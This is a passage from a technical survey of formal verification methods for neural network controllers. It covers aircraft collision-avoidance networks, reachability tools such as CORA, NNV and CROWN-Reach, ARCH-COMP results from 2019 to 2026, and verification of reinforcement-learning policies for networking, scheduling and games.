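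In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) returned to the original 45 networks and allowed the speeds to vary. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so each grid cell has exactly one advisory, which a tool can find just by running the network, whatever its size. They then worked backwards from collisions to check whether any could have started outside the system's range.

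The analysis found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one of them, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turns it back into it. The collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. Random testing can easily miss such cases. When the aircraft were also converging in altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions.

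Bak and Tran proved safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof covers a version of the system with rounding, checked once a second, and does not apply to the original system.

### Six unsafe networks out of eight

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to get a closed-loop guarantee from an open-loop check. They start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the acceptable commands in each state. For a car following another, full braking is always acceptable, while accelerating is acceptable only if the gap is large enough. Differential dynamic logic is a formal logic for programs that interact with differential equations, and a theorem prover can use it to show that every controller obeying the envelope stays safe forever.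 The proof also provides an invariant, a set of states that such a controller never leaves. What remains is a question about the network π alone:

for every state x in the invariant, does the envelope allow π(x) in state x?

No tool has to follow the loop step by step, so errors cannot build up over time. But these conditions usually contain products of variables, which ordinary network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues approximate the products with linear pieces, run a standard verifier, and then check every suspected violation exactly.

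They applied this to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each (270 in total), using an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe. Related proofs without a time limit had covered at most 30 neurons in similar settings. There is one network for each previous advisory. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour. The other six failed, and the tool listed 5,259 to 49,428 regions of unsafe states for each, taking 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one example, the previous advisory is to climb, the network then advises a steep descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

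The two proofs hold for an intruder in level flight, at most 8,000 feet above or below the controlled aircraft. The near-collision must be 6 to 40 seconds away, and the controlled aircraft's vertical speed can be at most 100 feet per second. The proofs don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and they require the encounter to start inside the invariant. When the intruder climbs or descends, these two networks also have counterexamples.

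This is consistent with the earlier proof for VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states an encounter can reach from its beginning under the network's advice, while Teuber and colleagues required a safe advisory in every state of the invariant, including states the network's advice might never lead to. The two studies also differ in network size and in their assumptions about pilots. The later guarantee is more useful if something other than the network, such as a pilot ignoring earlier advice, may have led to the current state.

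### Taylor models and the first general tools

The aircraft methods depend on a small set of advisories or on an envelope already proved safe. Most controllers output continuous commands and have no such envelope. Schilling and Zimmermann showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such control loop, whether it stays safe over unlimited time. The first general tools therefore fixed a number of steps and computed an over-approximation of the reachable set.

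Several of them use Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I, such that f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in a stated range. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

sin x lies in x − x³/6 + [−0.00027, 0.00027].

The polynomial records how quantities depend on each other, so subtracting this model from itself leaves an error of only ±0.00054, whereas plain ranges would leave almost ±1.

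One turn of the loop takes four steps.

1. The tool holds the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval: x_k lies in p_k(x_0) + I_k.
2. It finds a polynomial that approximates the network over the current range of states, with a guaranteed error of at most ε.
3. It substitutes the first polynomial into the second, which gives the command as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval.
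4. It solves the plant's equations over one control period in the same form, and moves all terms above a chosen degree into the interval.

A polynomial of degree 4 has at most 210 terms in six variables and 1,820 in twelve, so it grows far more slowly than a Hamilton–Jacobi grid as variables are added.

The early tools differ mainly in how they handle the network. Sherlock fits a polynomial to sampled outputs of a ReLU network and bounds the error with a mixed-integer solver. ReachNN builds its polynomial from the network's outputs on a regular grid and bounds the error using a limit on how steeply the output can change, so it also works with activation functions other than ReLU.

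Verisig needs no fitted polynomial. It handles networks whose neurons use the sigmoid σ, a smooth S-shaped function, and converts them into an equivalent system of differential equations for Flow\*, the Taylor-model library. The conversion relies on a property of the sigmoid: for a fixed input v, the function s(t) = σ(tv) satisfies

s′ = v·s(1 − s), with s(0) = ½,

and reaches σ(v), the neuron's output, at t = 1. Flow\* can therefore compute the network in the same way as the plant.

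NNV uses star sets in place of Taylor models. A star set contains all points c + Vα whose coefficients α satisfy some linear inequalities. A weighted sum maps a star set exactly to another star set, and a ReLU splits it in two if the neuron's input can have either sign. This makes the analysis exact for linear plants with ReLU controllers (*NNV*, 2020). But the number of pieces can double at every such neuron, so large initial sets take a lot of computation. For nonlinear plants, NNV over-approximates with zonotopes.

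### How the error grows

Suppose each step stretches the existing error by a factor L and adds a new error ε. After N steps the total is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴺ⁻¹).

Over 20 steps this comes to about 5ε for L = 0.8, 20ε for L = 1 and 187ε for L = 1.2.

The factor L can exceed 1 even when the loop is very stable. For example, if a plant has next state x + u and its controller has command u = −0.5x, each step halves the state, so any actual deviation shrinks to about a millionth in 20 steps. But a tool that stores the error as a plain interval treats the errors in x and u as independent and adds them, so the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, or more than 3,000 in 20 steps. A Taylor model avoids this growth in its polynomial part, but its error interval still grows this way unless the tool also tracks the errors symbolically.

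A wider interval makes the next step worse because the network has to be approximated over a larger range of states, which raises ε. This feedback can soon make the computed set useless. Shorter integration steps reduce the plant's share of the error. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) follows the ACAS Xu loop with several small boxes per control period, because a single large box would contain many states that the aircraft cannot reach.

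### The 2019 benchmark collection

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) published a common set of problems for these tools in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, with plants of two to six states and networks of eleven to a few hundred neurons. They warned that simply joining a network verifier to a tool for nonlinear plants leads to "severe overestimation errors". The table shows the six problems they describe in full, and the collection also has eight from earlier work on Sherlock.

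| Plant | States | Hidden neurons | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 32 | reach the hilltop within 50 seconds |
| Pendulum on a cart, linear | 4 | 10 | bring the pendulum upright within 12 seconds |
| Pole on a cart, nonlinear | 4 | 84 | stay within 15 degrees and settle upright within 12 seconds |
| Acrobot (two linked pendulums) | 4 | 30 | swing the lower link up within 20 seconds |
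| Quadrotor | 6 | 40 | stay within 0.32 metres of a path for 10 seconds |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 60 to 200 | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds |

The count of eleven neurons includes an output neuron, so the smallest network has ten hidden neurons. The quadrotor has six states, half as many as in the later competition problem, because the model treats its tilt angles as commands that take effect immediately.

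*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) records that three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) attempted five problems in the first round of the competition. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give one worked proof, for a cruise control network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 100 in total. The car in front brakes suddenly, and NNV shows in 305 seconds of computation that the car behind keeps its distance. The plant has six states and is almost linear, with a small friction term, and the proof covers a horizon of five seconds. Four of the states vary at the start: the front car's position by 20 units, the rear car's by 1, and the two speeds by 0.2 each.

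## Checking trained policies in computer systems and games since 2018

Many neural controllers run software instead of physical machines, choosing the quality of a video stream, the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, or the next job for a server cluster. Engineers usually train these controllers by reinforcement learning and call them policies. The internet has no equations of motion, so proofs about these policies need another kind of plant model, often little more than a rule about which inputs can follow which. Most of the proofs cover one to ten decisions, and a few hold for runs of any length.

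### One decision at a time

*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool called Verily and tried it on three systems. DeepRM assigns jobs in a computer cluster, Pensieve picks the bitrate for the next few seconds of a video, and Custard adjusts the sending rate of an internet connection (congestion control). Verily sends its queries to Marabou, a solver of the same kind as Reluplex.

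DeepRM failed three of four requirements. When the cluster was idle and one large job was waiting, the network always started the job. But when half of the processors and memory were free and five small jobs were queued, it sometimes waited. When everything was in use, it sometimes tried to start a job, whether the queue held small jobs or large ones. Each check took a few seconds because the requirement fixed most of the inputs. Some of the remaining inputs are used only to draw an image of the cluster's workload, yet Kazak and colleagues found that certain values of these inputs were enough to trigger a bad decision.

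Pensieve failed both of its requirements, which were to choose the highest bitrate in good conditions and the lowest in bad conditions. Its inputs include recent download times and recent speeds, whose product has to equal the size of the downloaded piece of video. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the researchers fixed the download times and ran 160 queries for each requirement, at about 40 seconds each. The queries found violations, but they could not have proved that there were none. In 55 of the violations in good conditions, the network chose the lowest bitrate.

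Marabou showed in about a minute that a ReLU network similar to Custard cannot get stuck at a constant low rate on a link that it has to itself. The researchers trained this network because Custard's neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, which Marabou could not handle. In a stuck state, the recorded rates and delays are constant, no packets are lost, and the policy leaves the rate unchanged, so the next state is identical to the present one. The proof does not rule out other ways of getting stuck, such as alternating between two low rates.

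### Unrolling the loop

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that all these checks concern a single run of the network. Their tool, whiRL, follows a policy through several decisions. They listed 13 learned controllers for computer systems, and none of those with a fixed size had more than about 1,500 neurons. They attribute this to engineers choosing the inputs by hand, so the network doesn't have to extract features from raw data as an image classifier does. They verified three of the smaller controllers.

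| System | Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | congestion control | 30 | 48 |
| Pensieve | video bitrate | 25 | 384 |
| DeepRM | job scheduling | at least 2,400 | 20 |

DeepRM has the most inputs and the fewest neurons, because its input is an image of the cluster's workload.

Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its ten most recent rate changes. The sign of its output determines whether the sending rate rises, falls or stays the same. Suppose that a link has almost no buffer, so it drops excess packets instead of queueing them. Aurora then records short delays but heavy losses, and if this continues it should eventually lower its rate. Call a state bad if all of the following hold:

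- The ten latency gradients, which measure the trend in delay, are between −0.01 and 0.01.
- The ten latency ratios, which compare the delay with the shortest delay so far, are between 1 and 1.01.
- The ten sending ratios, which compare packets sent with packets received, are at least 2.
- The network's output is zero or positive, so the rate does not fall.

A policy violates the requirement if it can stay in bad states forever.

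The plant model consists mainly of one rule, T, which drops the oldest three statistics from the history at each step and adds three new ones. The model does not include link capacity or competing traffic, so the new statistics can take almost any value. It therefore over-approximates real links, which means that a proof carries over to them but a counterexample may be impossible in practice.

Bounded model checking searches for violations of a fixed length k. For this requirement, the solver looks for states x₁ to x_k such that

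T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k, every xᵢ is bad, and x_k = xᵢ for some i < k.

The last condition closes a loop that the system could repeat forever.

To answer this question with a network verifier, whiRL combines k copies of the network into one large network, with constraints between the copies to enforce T. A network of n neurons becomes one of kn, and the worst-case number of combinations of active and inactive neurons rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. The number of inputs grows more slowly, because neighbouring copies share nine of their ten history entries. The table gives the sizes for Aurora, calculated from these rules, and the reported run times.

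| k | Hidden neurons in all copies | Distinct inputs | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 144 | 36 | seconds |
| 6 | 288 | 45 | minutes |
| 8 | 384 | 51 | hours |
| 9 | 432 | 54 | no answer in 24 hours |

Unrolling keeps every dependence between one decision and the next, so it avoids the over-approximation that accumulates in the step-by-step methods used for physical plants. However, the solver has to handle all the steps at once.

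The search found no bad loop up to k = 8. It did not rule out longer loops or infinite runs that never repeat a state. Such runs are possible because the statistics are real numbers.

### From k steps to runs of any length

Amir, Schapira and Katz closed this gap with k-induction in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For the same requirement, the solver looks for any k consecutive bad states, which can start anywhere and need not form a loop. A run that stays bad forever would contain such a stretch, so if the solver shows that none exists, the requirement holds for runs of any length. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, and the tool tries a larger k.

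To prove that a bad state never occurs, k-induction checks that no run reaches one in its first k steps. It also checks that k good states in a row, starting anywhere, are never followed by a bad one.

Aurora passed at k = 5 after about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. It therefore lowers its sending rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss with short delays. The unrolled network had 240 hidden neurons, fewer than the networks in the loop searches that ran for hours without a result.

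The proof covers 30 state variables and has no time limit. But the plant only shifts values along a list, so 27 of the 30 variables are copies of earlier values at each step. This makes the problem much easier than verifying a mechanical plant with 30 states. Aurora also used hyperbolic tangents, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. The proof applies to the retrained network, which earned similar rewards in training.

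Aurora failed a stricter version of the requirement, which was to lower its rate immediately. When losses were high but fluctuating, it sometimes kept its rate unchanged for one decision.

The results conflict for good conditions, when there are no losses and delays stay short. Eliyahu and colleagues refuted the requirement that Aurora eventually raises its rate in these conditions. Their counterexample, found at k = 2, is a loop in which the network lowers its rate to the minimum and stays there. Amir and colleagues report a proof of the same requirement, also at k = 2. The two results cannot both be right about the same network, because the loop contains two consecutive bad states and the proof rules out any such pair. The proof probably concerns a weaker requirement, that the rate eventually changes in either direction. Eliyahu and colleagues had left that requirement open, and slides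 from a talk by Amir and colleagues list the two requirements separately.

In the same work, Amir and colleagues used binary search to find the limits within which a requirement holds. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data, and the copies failed under different conditions even though their average rewards in training were similar. Some misbehaved only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while others misbehaved once the ratios went above a fixed value.

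### Video and job scheduling over several steps

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Pensieve over whole short videos, up to nine pieces of four seconds each. They required that the policy not stream an entire video at the lowest quality when the connection is fast, and the policy violated this requirement at every length they tried. At the same lengths, it met the opposite requirement, that it not keep choosing higher qualities on a slow connection. They suspect that the training reward explains the difference, because it penalised interruptions heavily and low quality only mildly.

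At k = 8, the unrolled Pensieve network has 3,072 hidden neurons, and the solver needed about an hour. It could not finish within a day on Aurora, which has only 432. Much of the difference is probably because the Pensieve queries fix some of the inputs, including one value in each pair of download time and speed. The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty when the input sets differ this much.

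Amir and colleagues later proved a narrow version of the slow-connection requirement at k = 1, in about 20 minutes. It covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, with the buffer fixed at one piece of video and the previous bitrate at the second-lowest. It requires only that the network not prefer the highest quality.

A single proof, which took a few seconds, explained the earlier DeepRM failures. When all five places in the queue hold identical jobs, the network always rates "start job 2" above "wait", however busy the cluster is. It therefore never waits in this situation, even when no resources are free, so the earlier counterexamples were its normal behaviour rather than rare exceptions.

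whiRL can also check a policy during training. Eliyahu and colleagues trained Aurora for seven rounds and checked it after each one. The requirements that held at the end already held after the first round, and the others never held at any point, so further training of the same kind would probably not have helped. A change to the reward, or a hand-written rule that overrides the network, seems a more promising remedy.

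### A scheduler that grows with its input

Decima is a graph neural network that schedules jobs on data-processing clusters. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which have to finish before others can start. Decima applies the same small networks at every stage and passes the results along the graph. Eliyahu and colleagues list it at 48 neurons, but the full calculation repeats them many times. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, wrote out this calculation for given sets of jobs. The median size was 5,845 neurons for five jobs and 10,997 for ten, in 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activations separately.

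The requirement was strategy-proofness, which means that users cannot get their jobs scheduled sooner by exaggerating their size. In each check, one user could inflate the number of tasks and the estimated duration by a factor of up to 20 for every stage that was ready to run. Decima passed if it still did not choose that user's job next.

Ordinary verifiers compute a range for each neuron, layer by layer from the inputs, and over 140 layers these ranges become too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues added a backward pass that assumes the bad outcome has happened and uses linear programming to find which values the earlier neurons must have had. In their small worked example, the forward pass puts one neuron between −0.1 and 1, while the bad outcome requires it to be −1.5 or lower. No value satisfies both, so the bad outcome is impossible. In a test with exaggeration limited to a factor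 of eight and no case-by-case search, the forward pass alone settled none of 298 queries, while repeated forward and backward passes settled 119.

The best configuration, which used a factor of 20 and a complete search as a fallback, settled 275 of the 298 queries, each within an hour on 32 threads. Wu and colleagues report 257 proofs, 20 refutations and 28 open cases, which add up to 305 rather than 298, so the exact split is uncertain. Whatever the split, Decima is not fully strategy-proof. Its failure rate in normal use is probably lower than in these queries, because Wu and colleagues selected states in which the user's job was already close to being chosen.

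These are the largest networks in this line of work, but the input sets are small. Only two numbers vary for each stage that is ready to run, and in 206 of the 298 queries the user's job had at most three such stages. So a proof about an 11,000-neuron network typically covers a set with at most six dimensions, around one particular collection of jobs.

Wu and colleagues also checked Decima over five consecutive decisions, with five jobs and exaggeration up to a factor of ten. Their plant model specifies how each scheduling decision changes the job data. A decision affects only some of the jobs, so the tool re-encodes those and reuses the encoding of the rest. This cut the average time for listing all possible sequences of decisions from about an hour to 19 minutes. Of 30 starting situations that a coarser encoding had handled poorly, the tool proved the five-step requirement for 22 and refuted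 it for eight.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Copying a policy's behaviour into a simpler model can also make verification easier. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains decision trees to imitate neural networks. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action.

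1. It runs the current policy, at first the network itself, and records the states that occur.
2. It labels each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. It draws a training set from all the states recorded so far, favouring those in which a wrong action is costly.
4. It trains a new tree on this set and returns to step 1. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

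V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first. When every action leads to the same reward, the weight is zero and the tree can ignore the state. This keeps the trees small. For a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

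The main proof concerns a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play against three walls. The game has five continuous states, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. The ball moves in straight lines and bounces without losing speed, so the plant is piecewise linear, as is a decision tree. The whole game can therefore be written as linear conditions joined by "and" and "or", much like the encoding of a ReLU network. The policy never loses if a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so Bastani and colleagues only had to check 40 steps of play instead of an endless game.

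The first check failed because the 31-node tree made the paddle oscillate and sometimes miss when the ball was near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding a node at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine, and proved that either was enough. Each check took under five seconds with Z3, one of the general-purpose solvers that had failed on the aircraft networks.

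This guarantee covers the tree, not the network it imitates, so it is useful only if engineers install the tree in place of the network. The network did not make the mistake that the solver found in the tree, but it may make others that nobody has found.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the plant in the original Atari game, so they checked only robustness, meaning how far the seven inputs can move before the action changes. For the 769-node tree, this took under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. For a neural network trained on the same inputs, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of those states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

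Bastani and colleagues also proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a cart, a system with four state variables, but the proof covers only ten steps of a linear approximation and ignores the approximation's error. Trees become large for harder tasks. The tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network. They did not verify this tree.

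### Grouping states by what is true of them

Planning problems, such as routing deliveries, usually have whole-number variables, so the number of states is finite but often very large. Predicate abstraction groups these states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) extended this method to neural policies.

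Suppose that a truck has fuel f and is at distance d from its destination, both whole numbers from 0 to 999. That makes a million states. Driving reduces f and d by one, and a detour reduces only f. The truck starts with f ≥ d and must not run out of fuel on the way. The single predicate "f ≥ d" divides the million states into two groups, and every failure lies in the group where it is false. Driving never makes the predicate false, because both numbers fall together. A detour does so only if f = d beforehand. One question about the network therefore remains:

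is there a state with f = d > 0 in which the network chooses the detour?

If a solver shows that there is none, the truck always arrives, and the solver has proved this without running the network on each state separately.

With p predicates there can be up to 2ᵖ groups, and each possible move between two groups needs a question like this one. Questions about the network take the most computation, so Vinzent and colleagues first try relaxed versions that are faster to answer and can often rule out a move without the full question. In their experiments, the method could outperform both explicit enumeration of the states and checks of bounded length.

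The plant model is exact but restricted to a set of automata with bounded whole-number variables, linear conditions and linear updates (Vinzent and Hoffmann 2021, a poster with the same title). The guarantee covers the trained network itself, and it has no time limit because the groups include every state the policy can reach.

Choosing the predicates is difficult. If they are too coarse, the abstraction contains false paths to failure, which the real system cannot follow because the plant does not allow them or because the network would never output the actions they require. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, automated the choice with a tool that examines each false path, adds predicates that exclude it, and tries again. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, by Vinzent, Wu and colleagues,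 used predicates tailored to the policy being verified.

### Visiting every state

When there are few enough states, a program can run the network on each one. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) combines this with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an event is in a system with random outcomes. The plant model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state.

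COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates the requested probability or average. COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so the network can have any size or architecture. The result applies to the trained network itself.

| Problem | States reached | Quantity | Result |
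|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 14 | probability of falling into the water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 252 | probability of running out of fuel | 0 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,000,000 | average time until a collision | 471 steps |
| The same, 11 × 11 grid | 1,771,561 | average time until a collision | 546 steps |
| The same, 12 × 12 grid | 2,985,984 | average time until a collision | failed |

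Only the taxi result is a safety proof. The others measure how often or how soon the policy fails, which testing could only estimate.

The last three counts are the sixth powers of 10, 11 and 12, as expected for three objects with two coordinates each. The same growth limits Hamilton–Jacobi grids at the same number of dimensions. The largest successful check has six variables with 11 values each. Gross and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory. A larger computer would go further, but not by many variables, because a seventh with 11 values would mean 19 million states.

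Fixing the policy before building the model saves a lot of memory. On the 10 × 10 grid, the full model with every possible action has 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Keeping only the actions that the network chooses leaves 29 million. The taxi problem shrinks from 8,576 states to 252. Building the model takes most of the time. On the 11 × 11 grid, it took 65 minutes, while the calculation took five.

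The result depends on the model being accurate. Engineers may train the policy in one simulator and verify it on a separately written model, and COOL-MC does not check that the two agree.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) examines policies that choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a model of intensive care with hundreds of states. The model is small enough to check even without first restricting it to the actions a policy chooses.

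Continuous states cannot be listed this way. *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) groups them into regions with flat faces and gives each move between regions a range of probabilities. The method also handles policies that choose actions at random, which whiRL does not. It computes an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. To find the ranges, it has to encode the network's neurons for a mixed-integer solver, so the network's size and type matter again.

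## Twelve states in the annual verification competition, 2019 to 2026

For plants with equations of motion, the most regular record of progress is the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the pendulum and the quadrotor described earlier. Every year, research teams run their tools on a shared list of control problems and publish the results in a joint report. In every round since 2022, the largest plant in a successful proof has had 12 states and the largest network has had 500 neurons. Since then, the tools have mostly improved in speed.

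### Results by year

In the first round, in 2019, the three tools verified an average of fewer than two of the five problems, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*. By 2021 there were seven problems, and the tools had a success rate of 60 per cent. The rate was 75 per cent in 2022, although the organisers had added three problems, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*.

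One of those three was a spacecraft docking problem, and another was probably the quadrotor. Two tools, CORA and the Taylor-model tool POLAR, verified the quadrotor in 2022. The competition already had a 12-state plant, an airplane from a set of examples written for the 2020 round, but the airplane's controller does not meet its requirement.

The table counts instances, each a combination of a plant, a network and a requirement. An instance counts as proved or refuted if at least one tool settled it on the full initial set. Statistical results do not count.

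| Year | Tools | Most states in a proof | Most neurons in a proof | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 12 | 500 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | 500 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | 500 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | 500 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
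| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 | 500 | 14 | 7 | 2 |

Two of the four additional proofs in 2024 concern a new robot navigation problem. The other two concern pendulum problems that the organisers changed after the controllers had failed in earlier years. For the single pendulum, they lowered the largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175 radians. This removed the upper corner of the initial set, where a run starts that misses the target, and every remaining run reaches it.

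Eight of the 23 instances since 2024 come from one problem, the aircraft system VerticalCAS, which in the competition uses nine networks of 100 neurons each. Three of the eight are proofs and five are refutations. The aircraft must stay apart whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Most teams assume the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together, so their proofs don't cover the full requirement.

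### Lines around a neuron

At every control step, a tool has to bound the commands the network might output. The tightness of the final result depends largely on how well these bounds preserve the link between command and state.

CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation, which encloses each neuron between two straight lines. Suppose that the input v of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

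a·v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and a is commonly set to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, because this keeps the area between the lines small. If v cannot change sign, the neuron is linear and needs no approximation.

For a small closed loop, take a plant whose next state is x + c, where the command c comes from a network with one neuron:

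c = −0.5 ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 3.

The two lines are

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.75.

Multiplying by −0.5 reverses the inequalities, and adding x gives

0.625x − 0.375 ≤ next state ≤ 0.5x.

So the next state lies between −1 and 1.5, which happens to be the exact range. With separate ranges for the state (−1 to 3) and the command (−1.5 to 0), the computed range would be −2.5 to 3, more than twice as wide.

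In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and works back towards the inputs. To find an upper bound on the output, it replaces each neuron by its upper line where the weight in front of it is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative, until only the inputs remain. This can cancel errors that seem unavoidable when each neuron is considered separately. For example, the two-neuron network that computes the absolute value of x has the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the calculation proves that the output never exceeds 1 without checking any of the four cases.

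Sasaki and colleagues describe how CROWN-Reach combines these linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant, which the Flow\* library computes. The bounds also work for smooth neurons such as sigmoids, with different bounding lines. Computing the network bounds mostly involves large matrix products, which run well on GPUs, while the Taylor models run on CPUs.

### Splitting the initial set

When the bounds are too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set, which is a form of branch-and-bound. Splitting the one-neuron example at x = 0 makes the neuron inactive in one piece and active in the other, so both analyses are exact.

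The pieces can be checked in parallel, but cutting each of six ranges into eight would give 262,144 pieces. Tools therefore cut only some of the ranges.

Weak bounds can require many pieces even for a small plant. In 2025, NNV needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds to verify the single pendulum, which has two states and a 50-neuron controller, while CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025).

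### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

JuliaReach represents the network's possible outputs as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of directions g₁ to g_p, and contains all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with every α between −1 and 1.

A weighted sum transforms a zonotope exactly, because it only changes the centre and the directions. For a ReLU, the tool uses two parallel lines and adds one new direction to cover the space between them. In the one-neuron example, x = 1 + 2α, and

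ReLU(x) = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375β

for some β between −1 and 1. The next state is then 0.4375 + 1.25α − 0.1875β, which ranges from −1 to 1.875. This is far tighter than separate ranges would give, but slightly looser than CROWN's result, because the lower line has to be parallel to the upper one.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients can also appear as products and powers. The set can therefore have curved edges, and the tool can approximate a neuron by a curve instead of a line. For an input v between −1 and 1,

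- a straight line gives ReLU(v) in 0.5v + [0, 0.5];
- a quadratic curve gives ReLU(v) in 0.5v + 0.5v² + [0, 0.125].

The curve leaves a quarter of the error, but squaring an expression with p terms can produce p(p + 1)/2 different products, and later layers multiply these again. A tool that used a curve for every neuron would soon have too many terms.

For the quadrotor in 2022, CORA approximated the first layer of neurons with quadratic curves and the rest with straight lines. In 2023 it refined its approximations automatically. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that straight lines for all neurons would not have been enough to verify the quadrotor.

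CORA also runs random simulations before attempting a proof. If a simulated run violates the requirement, the tool repeats that run as a reachability calculation, because a simulation has rounding errors and so does not prove the violation.

### Interval embedding

The simplest way to track a set of states is to enclose it in a box and follow the box's bounds. With n state variables, the box has n lower and n upper bounds, which immrax treats as the 2n states of a larger system. Each upper bound moves at the highest rate found anywhere on its face of the box, and each lower bound at the lowest rate. A single simulation of the larger system then gives boxes that contain every run of the original system, apart from numerical error.

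This is very fast, but a box cannot record how the states depend on each other. Consider a cart on a spring, with position p and velocity s:

p′ = s, s′ = −p.

The true set of states rotates without growing. In the embedding, the range for p widens at a rate equal to the width of the range for s, and vice versa. If both widths start equal, they grow like eᵗ, a factor of 148 after five seconds.

The competition's cart with a rotating weight (TORA) contains almost exactly these equations. For that problem, immrax replaces boxes with polytopes, which can have slanted faces, and moves them along with a central run of the system. Both methods take their bounds on the network from CROWN. immrax verified two of the TORA controllers in 0.04 seconds each, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 seconds for CORA, but it solved a slightly different problem because it assumes continuous updates.

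The tool has no result for the quadrotor in 2025 or 2026. For a six-state problem about the orientation of a rotating body, the 2026 results table marks the tool's outcome as a refutation, but the text beside it describes a successful verification.

### The quadrotor from 2022 to 2026

The quadrotor's network has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there, within a horizon of five seconds, or 50 control steps. The table gives the run times, in seconds, of all proofs for the full initial set.

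| Year | CORA | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,943 | POLAR: 647 |
| 2023 | 358 | none |
| 2024 | 215 | CROWN-Reach: 3,465 |
| 2025 | 30 | CROWN-Reach: 3,485 |
| 2026 | 33 | CROWN-Reach: 3,466 |

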